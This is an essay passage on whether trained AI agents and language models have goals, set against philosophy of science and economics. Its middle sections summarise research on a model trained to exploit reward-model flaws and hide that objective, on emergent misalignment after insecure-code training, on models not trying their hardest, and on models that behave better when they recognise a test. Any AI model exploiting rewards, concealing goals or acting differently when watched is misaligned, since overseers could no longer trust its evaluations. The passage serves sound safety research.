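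In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The researchers could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even allowing for how far it would have to walk. It resembles the invented agent that turned aside only for nearby coins, and neither "it wants the cheese" nor "it wants to reach the corner" describes it well on its own.

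About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. By looking at pictures of these grids, the researchers found 11 channels in which activity followed the cheese. They then ran the network on one maze while replacing the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the agent mostly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

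The researchers changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting one point in one channel to a high value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They couldn't send it everywhere, and sending it to places far from its usual route to the corner was harder. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

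Mini and colleagues call these channels representations of a goal, but the channels might equally be the agent's beliefs about where the cheese is. Someone who wants cheese but has a false belief about where it is will go to the wrong place, as the edited agent did.

Another experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers recorded how the network's activity changed when they put cheese in a maze. Subtracting this change made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, and it often acted as if it could not see the cheese. Adding the change a second time did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, though we might expect it to if the change represented a desire. The agent presumably approaches the place marked in these channels because of how later layers use them, which the researchers did not work out.

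The edits are good evidence that the channels help produce the agent's behavior, but they tested a different kind of prediction from the one developers need. The researchers could predict roughly what the agent would do after they altered its network. To predict what the unaltered agent would do in a given maze, they used measurements of the maze and the agent's past choices, not the channels.

### Reading plans in Sokoban and chess

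More recent studies have found plans inside agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The agents' designers did not build in a model of the game or a method for planning.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, which way the agent would next push a box from it. The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's activations than when given only the board. Together, their predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent sometimes abandoned an impossible route for a longer one, and the researchers could make it take a different route by editing its plans.

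In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plans in an agent of the same type without probes. They identified 59 of 96 channels as what they call path channels, where high activation at a square means that the agent intends to move, or to push a box, in a certain direction from there. Erasing what these channels had stored from one step to the next reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%.

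The network builds a plan in these steps:

1. It marks the first squares of possible routes, starting from both the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends each route square by square until the two ends meet.
3. If a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the dead end.
4. Where two routes compete, the one with stronger activation suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to predict a choice that would surprise someone who had seen only the agent's behavior, which suggests that it prefers short routes. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, and it usually takes the shorter of two routes. However, its path channels do not seem to represent a route's length. The agent normally takes the shorter route because the two ends of a shorter route meet sooner, so the researchers expected it to choose a longer route if that one was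 nearer to completion.

The researchers built a level with one route of length 7 and another of length 13, and started the agent with both routes partly drawn in its memory. When each route needed two more squares to be complete, the agent took the longer one, which had the stronger activation. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it took the shorter one. This supports the second premise better than the edits to the maze agent do, because two descriptions that agreed about ordinary play gave different predictions, and the one based on internals was right. But this is a single level, and the researchers had to write the starting plans into the agent's memory.

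Internals also helped to explain a failure. The agent trained on ten-by-ten boards, and it fails on one type of zigzag level when the board is larger than 15 by 15. The researchers saw that activations in the network faded as a route grew longer, so the plan never reached its end. When they multiplied the strength of the relevant connections by 1.2, the agent solved these levels on boards of up to 25 by 25. The agent had been planning to reach the target all along and failed for lack of capability, though an observer who saw it leave a box short of the target might have wondered whether it was pursuing something else.

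Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their agent is a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. They argue that activation in the path channels acts partly as a measure of value, since targets raise it and obstacles lower it. This measure differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step.

If they are right, at least one trained agent contains a learned objective. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires that objective to be explicitly represented. In this agent, the same activations serve as both the plan and its score, and the apparent preference for short routes comes from the way the plan grows. An investigator could identify the targets the agent plans to reach, but might not find a separate goal that someone could replace while leaving the planning intact.

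The researchers found the same main structures in four other networks that started from different random values. They still can't explain when an agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan.

Researchers have also found planning in chess networks, but it is a less reliable guide to what they do. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network of the chess program Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines of play. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that expectations Leela learned from training can override the results of looking ahead. In those positions, an investigator who predicted the network's move from a correctly identified look-ahead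 could still be wrong.

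## Predicting what language models will do in new conditions

A Sokoban agent only pushes boxes, but a language model may write a poem in one conversation and repair software in the next. Its training has two main phases. The first adjusts the network to predict the next word or part of a word in a vast amount of text. People or other AI systems then rate its responses, and further training makes highly rated responses more likely. Neither phase gives the model one fixed target like a coin or a box. Researchers need to say what it would mean for a language model to have a goal before they can test whether its internals reveal that goal.

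### Whether the outputs are stable enough

Goldstein and Levinstein's crucial question in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They consider this question under two philosophical traditions. Interpretationism, which includes Dennett's view, is close to instrumentalism about goals. Representationalism also requires suitable internal representations, which makes it close to realism.

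The instability of language models' behavior is a problem for both realism and instrumentalism. A small change in a prompt's wording can change a model's behavior a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one end by many different means. A representation that guided behavior under one wording but not another would also be a poor candidate for a belief or desire.

Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. One is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. The other is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may produce all the different outputs, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes. On the first reply, a thousand well-behaved conversations may be little help in predicting the next one. On the second they may help a lot, but only if the goal rules out some behavior,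 and almost any helpful answer would fit "pleasing the user".

Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, look more purposeful. They break a task into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. But as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the user supplies the objective, a new session usually starts without memories of the last, and the agent's behavior may come from a mix of competing influences. They leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman returned to the question in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025).

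Asking the model what it wants is unlikely to settle the matter. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses the view that language models transmit information as printing presses do, and that even their new sentences may get their meaning from text that people wrote. If so, a model that writes "I want to help" may be no more sincere than Block's conversation machine. Researchers have therefore begun to study what models choose.

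### Choices that the model has to carry out

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models pairs of tasks and made each model begin the task it picked. The models' choices were far from random. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

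The researchers expressed the strength of these preferences as differences in Elo rating, the scale used for chess players. A high likelihood of an unwelcome answer lowered a question's rating by 310 points. On this scale, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one with this probability:

1 / (1 + 10^(310/400)) ≈ 0.14

We would expect this from a system with a stable goal of pleasing the user. But training that discouraged upsetting answers could have produced the same avoidance without any such goal.

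More capable models had stronger preferences and were less likely to choose in circles, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. So instability may become less of an obstacle as models improve. Some instability remains, since several models strongly favored either whichever option came first or whichever came second, and Wang and colleagues had to correct for this.

Whether a model seems to act on its stated values also depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares what 24 models say they value in the abstract with what they choose in particular scenarios. When the models could answer the abstract questions by saying they had no preference, their stated rankings agreed much better with their forced choices in the scenarios. But when they could also decline to choose in the scenarios, many kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation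 between stated rankings and choices fell to zero or below.

### From choosing an outcome to working for it

If a model really has a goal, we expect it to do more than pick that goal from a list. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven language models. The researchers first asked each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from one country or another, and fitted a ranking to its answers. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting.

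They then gave each model a writing task presented as a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which did not see the promised outcome, judged which of the two entries was better. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures, and the experiment produced 8,400 pairs of entries.

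The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval, 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect in the expected direction.

This could have happened if the models were already writing as well as they could, or if the judges couldn't recognize better work. Zhou and Ackerman therefore varied other parts of the prompt:

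| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won by the changed version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The models could write better entries when told to, and the judges noticed the improvement. The promised outcome could also affect quality, since models wrote worse entries when winning would have funded something harmful.

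A ranking can therefore predict new choices almost perfectly without predicting how hard a model will work. A strong instrumentalist would conclude that "it wants to save these people more than those" was a worse attribution than its success at predicting choices suggested. But the result doesn't prove that the models had no such preference. Training may have taught them to write as well as the instructions demand, whoever benefits, just as a doctor may treat two patients equally well despite liking one more. The models also may not have treated the sponsor as real.

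Other experiments have had mixed results. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, argue that a model can't strategically pursue a misaligned goal unless its preferences influence its behavior. In their tests, models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had inconsistent or no effects on task performance. But *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. Preferences may affect persistence but not writing quality, or the difference may come from the models and tasks involved.

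Even when the new condition is only another kind of choice, a model's behavior can be hard to predict. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to predict what models would do in games from their answers to questions about their preferences. The researchers considered only the last round, so that a failure to plan ahead could not explain a wrong prediction. The predictions still differed from the observed results, most consistently on how much money the model itself would get.

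### How hard a model tries

Poor results may mean that a model lacks ability or that it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by fully using its capabilities:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the best average result achievable with the model's capabilities. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. Two randomly chosen blocks would make a tower of about 15 cm. Suppose a model can average 18 cm by measuring carefully, but actually averages 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67.

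To estimate R*, the researchers asked each model only to measure a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Most of the models tested, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

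The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks, and that order largely matched how willing they were to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. So a model's score on one task gives some indication of how hard it will try on another, at least among tasks with blocks. Everitt and colleagues measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that stopped measuring early may have been pursuing something else, such as giving short answers, which developers sometimes reward. We can't identify that other goal from their score, and hidden goals of this kind are what safety researchers most want to find.

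### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues reported an experiment in which they deliberately gave a language model such a goal. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* concerns reward models, networks that stand in for human raters by scoring a language model's responses during training. A language model that wanted high scores for their own sake might exploit a reward model's flaws instead of being helpful. The researchers created one as follows:

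1. They trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws.
3. They trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

They then tested the model on the other five flaws. It exploited these too, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

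Two descriptions fit the model's behavior on the first 47 flaws. It might have learned 47 separate habits, or it might have learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Only the second description predicts that it would exploit the other five flaws. This is the best example so far of a goal attribution correctly predicting a language model's new behavior when a list of habits did not. The prediction also required knowing the model's beliefs, because the same goal would have led to different behavior if the documents had described different flaws.

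The researchers knew the model's goal because they had trained it to have that goal. To test whether others could discover it, they asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them how it was trained. Three teams could examine both the model's network and its training data, and all three found the hidden goal within three days. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the goal.

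One method the successful teams used was to break the network's activity down into features, as researchers had done with Claude 3 Sonnet, and look for features connected with suspicious behavior. Another was to search the training data for documents about reward models. The model could also reveal its secret when an investigator had it write the user's side of a conversation, because it had learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant.

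A realist can point out that conversation alone was not enough for the fourth team, but the other three had access to both the network's internals and its training data, so the comparison can't show how much the internals contributed. The training data contained documents that described the flaws outright. A goal that arose by accident might leave no such documents, which would make internal evidence more valuable but give investigators less to check it against.

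### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Goals or something like them can also appear when nobody intends them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the problem. The trained model then began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

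In a second version of the training data, users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so training on insecure code was not enough to cause the misalignment. One explanation is that the first version taught the model to act like someone who harms people without telling them, while the second taught it to act like a helpful teacher.

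*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, gives evidence for this explanation. The researchers compared a model's internal features before and after training on bad examples and found several that had become more active. The most important one was also active when the model read lines spoken by morally dubious characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in an ordinary model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them.

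In some cases, the feature's activity provided a warning when the behavioral test did not. The researchers trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. When as few as 5% of the examples were incorrect, the feature could already be more active than usual, even though the test found no misaligned answers. Broad misalignment appeared only when at least a quarter of the examples were incorrect.

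This is the sort of evidence the realist's second premise needs, because models that behaved alike in a test differed internally in a way that was related to how further training of the same kind would change them. However, the researchers found the feature by studying models that were already misaligned, and someone who had never seen emergent misalignment would not have known which of thousands of features to watch. A longer behavioral test might also have caught a rare bad answer from the models that seemed unaffected.

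The feature indicates what kind of character the model is playing, but it doesn't represent a goal the way a map with a marked destination might. To predict what the model will do, we still have to ask what such a character would want, which means taking the intentional stance toward the character.

### Reading preferences from activations

A useful internal measurement should keep working when a model's character changes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers recorded which task a model chose from each of many pairs and used the choices to give each task a score. They then trained a probe to predict a task's score from the model's activations after it had read the task.

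This probe was trained only on the model's preferences in its usual role as an assistant. In that role, it scored harmful tasks lower than harmless ones. When the model played an evil character, it scored harmful tasks higher. It also predicted the preferences of other characters. So the characters seem to share some of the mechanism for evaluating tasks, and a probe can extract information from it.

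Of the results on language models, this one comes closest to showing that internal evidence about preferences carries over to new conditions. But a probe can detect a character's preferences only once the model has adopted that character, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a future conversation will bring out the evil character. Zhou and Ackerman's results also suggest caution in inferring other behavior from choices, since a probe that predicted which outcome a model would pick might reveal little about how well the model would work to bring it about.

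### The useless key

Researchers can more easily tell what a language model is trying to reach when it moves around a grid. Arghal and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public parameters, to go to a goal square and gave it a complete map in text. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. Someone who predicted that it would head for the goal square would have been right about as often in these new layouts as in the original ones.

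The model's detours for a useless key were harder to predict. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it closer to the key. In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in an identical grid without the key.

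Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. A person who knew only the instructions would not have predicted the detours, though someone familiar with the text that language models learn from might have. The researchers' probes could not have revealed an interest in keys, because they classified each square only as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

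The probes were more useful for explaining mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map a probe decoded from the model's activations. The model may have made many of these moves because it represented the grid inaccurately, rather than because it had stopped pursuing the goal.

But the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded grid did. On average, about 87% of the model's moves were right on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded one. The researchers could account for more moves by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

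They also trained probes to read the model's plans. From activations recorded after the model had reasoned about what to do, the best probe identified its next move 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Predicting further ahead was much harder. The best accuracy for the next five moves was 7.3%, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

Reading information from an activation does not prove that the model uses it there. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, the model's choice of move changed only if they replaced them in every layer at once. Replacing them in a single layer, at positions like those the probes read, had no effect. As with the attention heads in the bracket networks, a part of the network that helps an investigator predict behavior may do little to produce it. Chalmers's proposed thought-logging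 system would have to distinguish states that guide the model from information that can merely be read from its activations.

### Models that recognize tests

All of these experiments assume that a model treats a test like any other situation. If it can recognize tests, then all tests, however varied, share a feature that real use lacks, and deployment becomes a new condition. The test results would fit "it avoids harm" and "it avoids harm when someone is testing it" equally well, just as the coin agent's record fitted two goals.

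Bellot and colleagues' first theorem indicates how much this matters. Observers can rule out a decision only if the observed advantage of an alternative is greater than the share of cases in the record that lacked the new condition. Suppose the new condition is that the model believes its actions are real. If the model has recognized every test as a test, the record contains no such cases, so the share is 1 and observers can rule out nothing from the record alone. If it has recognized only one test in twenty, the share is 0.05 and the record may be very informative.

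Developers therefore need to know how often a model recognizes a test. Sometimes this is stated in the model's written reasoning, but a model may also recognize a test when its reasoning doesn't mention one. Internal evidence can help in those cases, even if nobody has found a goal. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model in 2025, describes a search for internal representations that distinguished artificial-looking scenarios from ordinary ones. The researchers then suppressed these representations and reran safety tests. The model misbehaved more often when some of these representations were suppressed.

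The model's good behavior in the original tests had depended partly on something it might not encounter in deployment. This experiment comes closer to what developers need than the edits to the maze agent did, because its purpose was to find out how the unaltered model would behave when it took a situation to be real. But suppressing a representation may have other effects, and a model that has lost its suspicion of artificial scenarios may also have become less cautious in general. To check the forecast, developers would have to compare it with the model's behavior in real use, where the mistakes they are trying to prevent can do harm.

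## Whether predicting from internals commits one to realism

The third premise of the realist's argument is that anyone who relies on internal evidence to predict a system's behavior is treating goals as real internal states. This premise combines three claims that can come apart:

1. Facts about a system's internals help us predict what it will do (the evidence claim).
2. Some internal structure produces the behavior that looks goal-directed (the causal claim).
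3. That structure is literally a goal (the goal claim).

Using internals to predict an AI system's behavior in new conditions requires only the evidence claim. Realism about goals also requires the causal claim and the goal claim, and neither follows from the fact that internals are useful evidence.

Li and colleagues found attention heads whose activity predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, even though the heads themselves worked against that rule. Internal evidence can therefore help predict behavior without identifying its cause. They compare their method to studies in genetics that link red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers. An anesthetist might check the dose because a patient has red hair, but dyeing the hair would not change the dose the patient needs.

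A structure can also cause goal-like behavior without being a goal. Suppose the coin agent's network contains a circuit that triggers a step to the right when the way is clear and a jump when it isn't. Someone who found this circuit could correctly predict that the agent would run past the coin on the ledge. But the circuit does not represent any outcome or compare actions by where they lead, so it would not count as a goal under Ngo and colleagues' definition.

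A structure that represents an outcome and affects behavior may still be a belief instead of a goal. In another example from Chalmers, an AI system represents members of a certain group as often being denied loans. This representation could be a belief or a goal, and either might affect the loans the system recommends. If the banks ended the practice and the system learned of this, a belief should change, but a goal could lead the system to keep recommending refusals.

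The goal claim also depends on what counts as a goal. Chalmers thinks that even a thermostat plausibly has the goal of reaching 70 degrees, in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. Many trained networks have goals in that sense, but saying so adds little to the causal claim. If a goal must be an explicit objective that a system uses to compare plans, as Hubinger and colleagues require of a mesa-objective, it is doubtful whether even the Sokoban agent that builds routes for its boxes has one.

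### Success on data a theory was not built to fit

The realist's best support comes from a similar debate about science. Scientific realists hold that we have enough evidence to believe that the theories of mature sciences are at least approximately true. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if they were not. However, a theory's fit with the data it was built to fit needs no miracle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes a stronger version of the argument, which counts only novel predictions. If a theory keeps correctly predicting results it was not built to fit, it probably describes something real.

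Some new results are better evidence than others. The philosopher Mario Alai proposed that a result is novel for a theory to the extent that theorists did not need it to build the theory, it was improbable beforehand, and it differs in kind from the data they used. Results from ten more levels with the coin at the far right would hardly meet the last two conditions. The Sokoban agent's choice of a longer route meets all three much better, because anyone who had only watched the agent play would have expected the shorter one.

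Whether a theory came before or after its data can matter even when the fit is equally good. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, attribute this to the risk of overfitting, which means fitting the errors in the data as well as the pattern.

Suppose a spring stretches by 1 cm for each kilogram that hangs from it, and a student's readings are all wrong by 1 cm:

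| Weight (kg) | True stretch (cm) | Reading (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |

The best straight line through the readings is 1 + 0.6 × weight, which misses them by 0.4, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.4 cm. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers instead of two and passes through every reading exactly. But for a weight of 5 kg, the line predicts a stretch of 4 cm, which is only 1 cm too little. The cubic predicts −10 cm, which would mean the spring gets shorter.

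The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a family of curves will predict new data:

score = log P(data | best-fitting curve) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the logarithm equals minus half the sum of the squared misses, apart from a constant that is the same for both curves. The scores are:

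line: −(0.16 + 1.44 + 1.44 + 0.16)/2 − 2 = −3.6

cubic: 0 − 4 = −4

The line scores higher although it fits the readings less well.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny proposed her theory after seeing part of the data, then accurately predicted the rest. Annie saw all of it before proposing hers. If they proposed the same theory, or if we can calculate and compare the theories' scores, it doesn't matter that only Penny made predictions. But if we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit the early data, and we have no such evidence about Annie. Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a bad method only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting.

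People who study networks run this risk, because they can search through thousands of features and choose their thresholds after seeing the results. Li and colleagues guarded against it by testing their predictors on networks that they had not used for fitting.

However, overfitting does not explain what goes wrong with the coin agent. Neither "it wants the coin" nor "it wants to go right" has numbers to adjust, and the record contains no errors to fit. Akaike's score estimates how well a curve will predict more data of the same kind, not how well it will extrapolate to different conditions. A 50 kg weight might bend the spring out of shape, and then even the true line would give the wrong answer. So we can trust an attribution in new conditions only if we have a further reason to think it will hold there.

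Realists also have to say which parts of a successful theory we should believe. Critics point out that many successful theories turned out to be false. Some realists reply that we should believe only the parts that produced the novel successes, since later theories tend to keep them. For example, they say that scientists rejected the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, but kept the parts that had produced its novel predictions. Critics answer that some false claims, including some that Johannes Kepler made in 1596, also produced impressive novel predictions.

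Under the realists' rule, the two clearest successes in AI support different claims. Taufeeque and colleagues' prediction of the Sokoban agent's longer route supports the causal claim, but it did not depend on calling anything in the network a goal. The experiment on hidden objectives produced a successful goal attribution, but the researchers based it on how they had trained the model and did not need to look inside the network. For the argument from novel prediction to support realism about goals, investigators would have to identify a goal inside a network and use it to predict behavior that other explanations would not lead us to expect.

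### What an instrumentalist can demand

An instrumentalist can also demand that a theory succeed in new conditions. Dietrich and List (2016) discuss van Fraassen's notion of empirical adequacy in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. A theory is empirically adequate if it is right about everything observable, and van Fraassen holds that scientists can accept and use such a theory without believing in the unobservable things it describes.

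On this view, novel success is a reason to expect more success. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, Dellsén (2025) describes predicted data as support for a hypothesis being "correct", and allows anti-realists to read "correct" as empirically adequate or reliable instead of true. Eric Barnes argues that a successful prediction supports the background beliefs that led someone to make it. But *Miracles, Trust, and Ennui in Barnes' Predictivism* notes that he allows that the empirical adequacy of those beliefs might be enough to explain the success.

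The curve-fitting example does not favor realism either, since Akaike's score estimates predictive accuracy. Sober (1999), in *Instrumentalism Revisited*, counts instrumentalism among the good ideas of the logical empiricists, early twentieth-century philosophers who tried to base knowledge on observation and logic. An instrumentalist can prefer the line to the cubic because simpler theories often predict better, without assuming that the world is simple.

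One gap in van Fraassen's definition of empirical adequacy, when applied to goals, is that it requires only that a theory be compatible with what happens, as Dietrich and List point out. An attribution as vague as "it wants to please the user" could therefore be adequate and still predict very little. An instrumentalist has to demand attributions that imply particular behavior.

The definition also covers only what actually happens. Suppose developers conclude that a system would misuse a payment network, so they never connect it to one. Their forecast is about something that will never happen, so no observable event could make it true or false. Yet developers most need to get forecasts of this kind right. To make sense of them, the instrumentalist has to go further than van Fraassen and accept facts about what the system would have done.

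A realist may reasonably argue that something inside the system must make these facts true, but the network itself can do this. It computes each move from its input and its parameters, so its parameters determine how it would respond to inputs it never receives. This also explains why internals might predict new behavior better than a record of past behavior. An instrumentalist about goals can accept all of this, because the parameters and activations of an artificial network are numbers that anyone with access can read. The realist and the instrumentalist disagree about whether any of those numbers amount to a goal.

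Li and colleagues have an instrumentalist aim. They treat nesting as "part of our scientific model of network behavior" and think it is enough to infer nesting from its traces, without insisting that a nesting mechanism exists. But they also describe the attention heads as informative traces that an algorithm has left, and an algorithm must exist to leave traces. So their explanation of why the heads predict nesting is more realist than their stated aim. They could drop the explanation and rely on the correlation alone, but only because they had 270 networks.

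### The same dispute about preferences in economics

Economists have argued for decades about whether preferences are mental states. Revealed preference theory holds that they are only patterns in what people choose. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces the theory to a 1938 paper in which Paul Samuelson tried to remove utility from economics because nobody seemed able to measure it. In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a similar view under the name "mindless economics".

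These economists still make predictions about unfamiliar choices. In the usual method, as Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe it in a passage Beck quotes, economists observe what people choose from some sets of options, find a utility function that fits those choices, and use it to infer what the same people would choose from new sets. This applies a behavior-fitted attribution to new conditions. The predictions can be wrong, but economists can make them without believing that the utility function describes anything in people's minds.

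Dietrich and List think preferences are real mental states. They argue that critics confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists study old pots, but their theories are about how people lived, and economists could likewise use only evidence about choices and still conclude that people have preferences. Their main argument is that we should normally believe in whatever our best scientific theories refer to, and nearly all theories of economic decisions refer to preferences or beliefs. They also reject attempts to replace preferences and beliefs with descriptions of brain processes.

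So realism is more independent of looking inside the system than the third premise implies. It doesn't require looking inside, and Li and colleagues show that someone can look inside without being a realist.

Dietrich and List also argue that the question matters for prediction, using an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who prefers larger apples at home takes the medium one when offered a large, a medium and a small apple, but takes the small one when only the medium and small apples are left. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest may want approval, or may be following a rule of politeness. If everyone else left the room, a guest who wanted approval might take the large apple, while one who followed the rule at other people's tables might still leave it.

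A better explanation may therefore carry over to unobserved choices. Dietrich and List cite the decision theorist Peter Wakker, who distinguishes models that only describe choices correctly from models whose processes also match those behind the choices. The first kind is good enough for a fixed range of cases that economists have chosen in advance, but Wakker expects the second kind to be more useful for unforeseen developments. This is a practical reason to look for real mechanisms, including in AI systems that people will use in ways their developers did not anticipate. But it does not settle whether a network contains a goal.

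Beliefs cause another difficulty for revealed preference theory. In an example that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam mistakes wasabi for avocado cream and eats a spoonful. An economist who concluded that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would probably make bad predictions. In *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020), Thoma accepts that economists must refer to some mental states to describe a person's options, but argues that they can still treat the preference itself as a pattern of behavior. Bellot and colleagues' medical AI presents a similar problem, because observers who knew its goal still needed to know what it believed about a second drug.

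Thoma later argued that the preferences in economic models are too detailed to be ordinary desires. Someone may drink coffee because it tastes better but switch to tea before an important meeting to stay calm. An economist who wants one consistent preference to cover both choices has to include the meeting in the description of the options, even though the person may not have thought about meetings when choosing coffee on a quiet day. Thoma also thinks it is useful to ignore the processes behind choices, because the same theory can then apply to people who decide in different ways.

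Beck replies that functionalism has the same advantage. Functionalists say that a state is a preference because of the causal role it plays, whatever it is made of. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that functionalist hypotheses amount to hypotheses about how inputs lead to outputs. If so, a functionalist who says that an AI system has a goal claims no more than a strong instrumentalist accepts. But the role Beck describes also includes relations to other mental states. Block's conversation machine could match Aunt Bertha's replies without having any states related in this way. A functionalist can therefore still distinguish the machine from Aunt Bertha, but has to say which relations matter.

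Dietrich and List's argument is harder to apply to trained networks, because it starts from theories that already refer to preferences and work well. Some successful accounts of networks use something similar, such as the values that Brown and Young's model assigned to colors and shapes, but others refer only to attention heads or path channels. If the best theory of a network doesn't refer to a goal, the argument gives us no reason to believe that the network has one.

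### Signs and causes in practice

Suppose investigators find a feature that is unusually active in models that later sabotage their users' work. Instrumentalists and realists would both treat it as a warning. An instrumentalist would measure the feature in more models and more kinds of task to see whether it kept predicting sabotage. A realist would try to find out what the feature affects, whether it represents an outcome, and whether changing it makes the model pursue a different outcome with the same skill.

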